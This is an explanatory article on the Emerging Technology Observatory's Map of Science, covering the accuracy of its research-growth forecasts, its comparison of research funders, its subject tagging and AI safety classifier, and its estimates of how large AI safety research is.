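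The 2012 set avoids this problem for its 2014 forecasts, because the team added later papers without using future citations. But the team estimated the formula's weights from the same clusters' results for 2013 and 2014. With only four weights and more than 160,000 cases, this probably inflated the results only slightly. The team also set the number of alarms at 1.5 times the number of clusters that later had extreme growth, and a real forecaster would not know that number in advance.

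### CSET's own backcasts

When CSET applied the formula to its own data, the results were weaker. Rahkovsky and colleagues made backcasts for 2014–2017, 2015–2018 and 2016–2019, with nine random runs of the clustering for each period. The average CSI was 0.17, and the runs ranged from 0.16 to 0.19. For AI clusters, whose papers changed more between runs, the CSI averaged 0.19 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, so a single run could have made the AI forecasts look much better or worse than they were on average.

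A CSI of 0.17 means that about 29% of alarms are right, if there are as many alarms as clusters with extreme growth. Of 2,000 alarms, about 580 would be correct and 1,420 false, and the formula would miss another 1,420 clusters with extreme growth. If 3.6% of clusters have extreme growth, random picks would be right about 4% of the time. The formula did much better than chance but fell well short of the FUSE target.

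The team blamed its data, which combined four databases and so had fewer recorded citation links between papers than Scopus would provide, and produced less distinct clusters. Another likely reason is that its historical snapshots contained less future information than the 2018 Scopus set.

### Six research funders

In the same paper, Rahkovsky and colleagues used the forecast to compare the AI research of six public funders. They started with 600 clusters in which more than half of the papers were about AI. The formula predicted extreme growth for 161 of these (27%) between May 2020 and May 2023.

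Most papers in the data acknowledge no funder, so the team could not compare the funders' totals fairly. For each funder, it calculated the share of papers in each cluster that acknowledged that funder, then took the median of those shares. It counted the funder as a contributor to every cluster where the share was above that median, which is about half of the 600.

| Funder | Share of its clusters with a forecast of extreme growth |
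|---|---|
| European Research Council (ERC) | 36% |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | 35% |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 31% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 30% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 27% |
| European Commission | 22% |

The NSF's 35% is about 105 of 300 clusters, compared with about 80 expected from random picks. The team described the funders' rates as only slightly above chance. That is fair for most of them, but the NSF and the ERC are unlikely to have done so well by luck.

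NSF and the ERC were not necessarily better at choosing fields that would grow. The study compared funders using forecasts, and at a CSI of 0.19, about two-thirds of the AI clusters forecast to grow fast would fail to do so, if as many clusters were forecast to grow fast as actually did. The formula may also favor some funders because it gives credit for papers in top journals and conferences. If NSF and ERC grantees publish there more often, their clusters will score higher for that reason alone.

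The forecast period ended in 2023, but no one seems to have published how accurate the forecasts were for these 161 clusters. Users can't repeat the comparison on the current Map because the Emerging Technology Observatory removed funder information from it in December 2025.

### The neural network

Only about 10% of the formula's predictions of fast growth were correct in use, a lower share than in the backcasts. In the data that ETO prepared for the new model, just under 9% of clusters had extreme growth. If the 10% comes from similar clusters, the old formula was barely better than picking clusters at random.

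Several things could have caused the decline. The weights came from Scopus data for 2013 and 2014, and CSET never re-estimated them for the 2021 forecasts. ETO has since changed its data sources and clustering method, and the pandemic disrupted publishing.

The formula's inventors had also moved on to larger sets of indicators. *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) lists 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters and records which clusters had extreme growth after 2016.

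ETO's neural network uses 141 features of each cluster, including its publication counts over time, age, mix of preprints and reviews, and international collaborations. ETO trained the network on forecasts for 2015 to 2022, with feature data going back to 2000. ETO used 80% of the clusters for training and the other 20% for testing.

Because extreme growth is rare, a network can get most answers right by always predicting "no". ETO therefore repeated the examples of extreme growth in the training data until the two classes were balanced. This makes the network more likely to predict "yes", which helps it identify more of the fast-growing clusters but tends to produce more false alarms.

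ETO reports "huge gains in predictive power" over the formula on the test clusters. This is the first published test of the forecast on the hybrid clusters. However, the test clusters cover the same years as the training clusters, so good results can't show that the network will still work when publishing habits change. The old formula's precision turned out to be low over time, and this test could miss a similar failure in the network.

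The other weakness is that the clusters may reflect papers published after the forecast date. ETO computed the clusters in 2025, so papers from 2016 to 2018 could have helped shape the clusters whose growth the network was "predicting" from 2015. Forecasts from 2022 may largely avoid this problem, because nearly all papers from 2023 to 2025 were too new to influence the initial clustering if ETO excluded papers less than 1,000 days old. A separate score for the 2022 forecasts would therefore be a better guide to the network's accuracy than one score for all years.

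The change also made individual forecasts harder to explain. A user who knew a cluster's four values could see why the old formula gave it a high score. The new model is a neural network with 141 features, so its forecasts have no such simple explanation, although ETO has published the code and the full list of features. ETO considered keeping a probit model because it would be easier to explain, but chose the neural network for its accuracy.

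The Emerging Technology Observatory still describes the old formula in its documentation. It also states there that about 5% of clusters have a forecast of extreme growth and that a cluster needs at least 20 papers from the past 12 months to get one, but these figures may not apply to the network.

For the July 2026 update, ETO used the network to forecast 2026, 2027 and 2028 from data up to the end of 2025. ETO standardizes the features within each year, which limits the effect of late-arriving papers. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2029 at the earliest.

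## Using the Map to find AI and AI safety research

Search results on the Map depend heavily on the filter thresholds the user sets. For AI safety, they also depend on a model that classifies which papers count as safety research.

### A search on AI and cybersecurity

A 2026 post, ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*, describes a search that anyone can repeat:

1. Choose both artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in the subject filter. This leaves 84 clusters.
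2. Require at least 1,000 papers from the past five years and a growth rating of 90 or higher. This leaves 8.
3. Require that at least 10% of a cluster's papers have an author at a Chinese organization. This leaves 3.

ETO keeps adding papers, so the numbers may have changed slightly since then.

Of the eight clusters, "Security and Safety of Language Models" (cluster 28702) had the highest growth rating, 99.97, which puts it among the 50 fastest-growing clusters on the Map. "Detection and Analysis of AI-Generated Text" (35124) had a rating of 99.77. The largest was "Privacy and Security in Federated Learning" (3388), with 5,020 papers in five years. In federated learning, several organizations train a model together without pooling their data. The eight also included "Federated Learning for Medical Data Privacy" (25455) and "Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning" (33683).

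A search for AI and cybersecurity can return clusters that seem unrelated to cybersecurity, such as one on synthetic data. This is because a cluster matches a subject if at least 10% of its recent papers have that subject's tag, and the papers tagged for AI need not be the ones tagged for cybersecurity. In a cluster of 1,000 recent papers, 100 could be about AI and another 100 about cybersecurity, with no paper about both. Users can raise the two percentages under "Advanced filters". If both are above 50%, some papers in each matching cluster must have both tags.

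The size threshold keeps out young fields. If researchers publish 100 papers on a new subject in its first year and the number doubles each year, the total is 700 after three years and 1,500 after four, so the subject would not pass the threshold until its fourth year. A search for new fields should start by lowering the size threshold, although growth ratings are less reliable for small clusters. In an earlier search across all subjects, ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* required 2,000 papers and the same growth rating of 90. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 clusters passed, and 21 of those were about AI.

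Lowering the growth threshold has a more predictable effect because the rating is a percentile. About 10% of all clusters score 90 or higher, and about 20% score 80 or higher.

The last step of the cybersecurity search uses a low threshold for Chinese authorship. It requires only 10%, while 25% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 had Chinese authors, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Two of the three remaining clusters involve federated learning, which ETO took as a sign of significant Chinese activity in that subfield, but a cluster could pass with a Chinese share well below that of AI papers overall. It is more surprising that five of the eight clusters fell short. Missing data may explain part of this, since a paper with no recorded country cannot count as Chinese.

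### How papers get their subject tags

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained its models for AI, computer vision, language processing, robotics and cybersecurity to predict the subject categories of arXiv papers from their titles and abstracts. Authors choose these categories, and editors correct them. ETO then ran the models on the rest of the corpus. A paper tagged for computer vision, language processing or robotics automatically gets the AI tag too.

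ETO uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google language model, to identify papers on large language models and computer chips. It first prompts the model to summarize a paper in one sentence. It then uses a second prompt to classify the summarized work as relevant to developing language models, to designing and making chips, or to neither. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes how CSET added these two subjects and cybersecurity to its older set of tags. Since the language model tag is for work on developing the models, a paper about students using chatbots would probably not get it.

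The corpus also contains a separate field called artificial intelligence, which is part of computer science. Software assigns fields by comparing a paper's text with Wikipedia articles. But according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, selecting artificial intelligence on the Map filters by the AI tag, not by this field. The tag is meant to catch AI research in any discipline, including medicine and materials science.

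All these tags apply only to papers from 2010 or later that have an English title or abstract. If 300 of a cluster's 1,000 recent papers have neither, 100 of the other 700 must be tagged for the cluster to reach 10%. A search is therefore more likely to miss subjects that researchers publish on mainly in other languages.

### The AI safety classifier

The same 10% rule applies to AI safety. A cluster with 600 papers from the past five years meets it if 60 have the AI safety tag, even if the other 540 are about something else. To get the tag, a paper must be relevant to AI according to one model and to AI safety according to another.

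ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions, with minimal harmful side effects. The definition is deliberately broad and covers explainability, unwanted bias, resistance to attacks, testing, human oversight and the alignment of AI with human values. It leaves out most work on privacy, arguments about what fairness should mean, and the use of AI to solve safety problems in other areas, such as crime prevention. It also usually leaves out research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential paper that set out technical problems for researchers to work on, might not qualify.

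Many of the Map's AI safety clusters cover topics other than whether advanced AI could escape human control. The ones that ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* highlighted were about data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

To build the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labeled each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of these papers, and their labels matched the ETO staff's 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules for guessing a paper's label, most of them based on keywords, venues or dates. It applied the rules to the labeled papers and 15,000 unlabeled AI papers, and trained a simple statistical model on the resulting guesses.

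ETO tested the classifier on papers it had set aside. Measured against the human labels, its precision was 73.1% and its recall 79.8%.

These scores may not hold for the whole corpus, because safety papers were probably much more common in the test. ETO also reports F1, which combines precision and recall. It was 76.3% for safety papers and 82.5% on average for safety and other papers, so it must have been 88.7% for the others. Together, these scores imply that about 31% of the test papers were about AI safety, though ETO doesn't report that figure. In 1,000 such papers, about 309 would be about safety. The classifier would find 247 of them and wrongly flag 91 of the other 691, or about 13%.

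Only about 2% of all AI papers get the tag. If the classifier wrongly flagged 13% of the papers on other subjects here too, far more than 2% would have it, so its false positive rate must be much lower in the full corpus. ETO's documentation doesn't give that rate, and small differences in it greatly affect precision. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI papers have the tag. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the papers on other subjects, about 5 of the 20 tags are wrong and precision is 75%. If it wrongly flags 1%, about 10 are wrong and precision is 50%.

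The human labels are also a limitation. Two people who each picked 31% of the papers at random would agree on about 57% of the papers, so 75% agreement is moderate. Many papers near the edge of the field could reasonably be labeled either way. Users can guard against both problems by raising the 10% threshold and reading the key papers of any cluster this excludes.

### Earlier searches with keywords

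Before ETO had an AI safety tag, researchers at CSET looked for safety clusters with keywords. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for work on three problems:

- **Robustness:** keeping AI systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.
- **Interpretability:** making it possible for people to understand how a model works.
- **Reward learning:** having a system learn its goal from people instead of specifying the goal directly.

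The authors chose 25 keywords, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning". They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it in many areas of machine learning. In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They then read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters with 15,197 papers remained.

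| Area | What the cluster was about | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Inputs designed to make a model fail (adversarial examples) | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Understanding neural networks and other models | 3,521 | 86% |
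| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from human behavior and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two clusters have two percentages because the main text and the appendix give different figures. The discrepancy doesn't affect the selection, since even the lower figures are well above 40%. None of the five rejected clusters was above 28%, so a somewhat different cutoff would have selected the same eight.

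The choice of keywords mattered more. Toner and Acharya found another cluster, of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, which included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They judged 41% of its papers relevant, but the cluster had not met their search criteria because it wasn't mainly about one type of technical safety research. They also warned that some work on reward learning was probably in general clusters on reinforcement learning.

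The eight clusters held less than 1% of the 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI. Toner and Acharya suggested that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research, but that figure covers only three areas and leaves out safety papers in other clusters.

CSET re-clustered the papers in August 2021, before the study came out, and the eight clusters disappeared. Toner and Acharya therefore listed the most similar new cluster for each one. For the largest of the eight, cluster 3735, this was cluster 2381. The new numbers are also out of date, because the Emerging Technology Observatory replaced the clusters again in December 2025.

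In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) searched for research on trustworthy AI. They took 13 terms, including safety, fairness, privacy and reliability, from a risk management guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. About 322,000 papers, or 14% of AI research, contained at least one of these terms. Many were irrelevant. For example, a paper about using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets also contains the word "safety". Toney and Probasco therefore looked for clusters in which at least 25% of the papers contained one of the terms, and found 18.

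Some terms identified a particular field much better than others. AI papers with the word "reliability" appeared in 15,103 clusters, but those with "fairness" appeared in only 958. Researchers in almost any area may say that their system is reliable, whereas fairness is more often a subject of its own.

Toney and Probasco identified five clusters whose share of papers with these terms had stayed high over time. Four of them, which included work on adversarial examples, data poisoning, testing and explainability, were also on Toner and Acharya's list of closest matches. The two teams used mostly different keywords, so the overlap is some evidence that these clusters represented real areas of research.

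The two searches differ most on privacy. Toney and Probasco's clusters include federated learning and differential privacy, a method for protecting individuals in a dataset. ETO's definition of AI safety excludes most such work. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 papers from five years in the 18 clusters, close to the roughly 30,000 with the AI safety tag, but many of the papers must be different.

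### The size of AI safety research

ETO estimates the size of the AI safety field by counting tagged papers in the Research Almanac, not by adding up clusters. This excludes irrelevant papers in safety clusters and includes safety papers in clusters about other subjects. The first estimate was about 30,000 papers. In 2025, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* raised it to 45,000 by including papers from 2023.

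ETO's *AI safety* has the newest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 papers with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 AI safety papers. Their share of AI research can be estimated from ETO's figure for AI in medicine, which is nearly 200,000 papers, or roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI papers, of which AI safety would be about 3%.

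| Years | AI safety papers | Share of AI research | Growth over the period | Share with American authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 315% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% | 312% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (inferred) | about 3% (inferred) | – | 21% |

The apparent rise from 2% to 3% is mostly due to rounding. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI papers for 2017 to 2022, so the 30,000 safety papers were about 2.5% of the total, compared with 2.8% in the newest data.

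The drop in the American share is also misleading. Thirty percent of 45,000 is about 13,500 papers, more than the 11,829 in the newest data. But the newest period replaces 2018 with 2024, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the total should have risen and the underlying data must have changed. In 2025, ETO dropped Web of Science and replaced its method for identifying authors' organizations, and either change could have removed American papers from the count. The rows of this table are therefore a poor way to judge whether the United States is losing ground. Growth rates within the newest data are better. In that data, Chinese output rose by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%, the latter probably from a small base.

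An independent count from 2026 produced different results. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Its definition of AI safety was narrower, with separate categories for fairness and for explainability, though it included interpretability. The model labeled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

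For 2019 to 2024 alone, the conference figure is 1.9%, somewhat below the 2.8% in ETO's data for the same years. Most of the growth came later, with about three-quarters of the safety papers in the conference count dating from 2025 and 2026, after ETO's data end. ETO's figure of 2% to 3% may therefore be well below the current share, at least at the leading conferences. But these conferences cover only a small part of AI research, and their accepted papers are weak evidence about work in hospitals, engineering departments or social science.

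### Paper counts and AI progress

Paper counts measure how much attention researchers give to a subject, not the quality of the work or what AI systems can do. ETO warns against using the Almanac alone to judge which countries or organizations are "ahead". Citation counts aren't a reliable measure of quality either. In ETO's 2025 update, AI safety papers averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI papers, but a paper can be cited often because its subject is popular or because other researchers dispute it.

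The number of papers a company publishes may be a poor measure of its influence. In the Almanac's list of companies, the German engineering company Robert Bosch is among the ten with the most AI safety papers, with 93. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable AI models, are not on the list. Both publish some of their safety research on their own websites, and the databases behind the corpus may not include it. Independent researchers also post work on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which the Map will usually leave out unless they also release it as a paper.

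Companies never release some of their safety work. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, which reported on ETO's first estimate, noted that technology companies would say they build safety into their products. Outsiders have no easy way to check how much work that involves, so neither a low paper count nor a company's assurances can prove how seriously it takes safety.

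Papers also appear too slowly to track what AI systems can do. Researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, so the figure doesn't describe every ability. At that pace, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years, the same length as the period for which ETO warns that its data may be materially incomplete.
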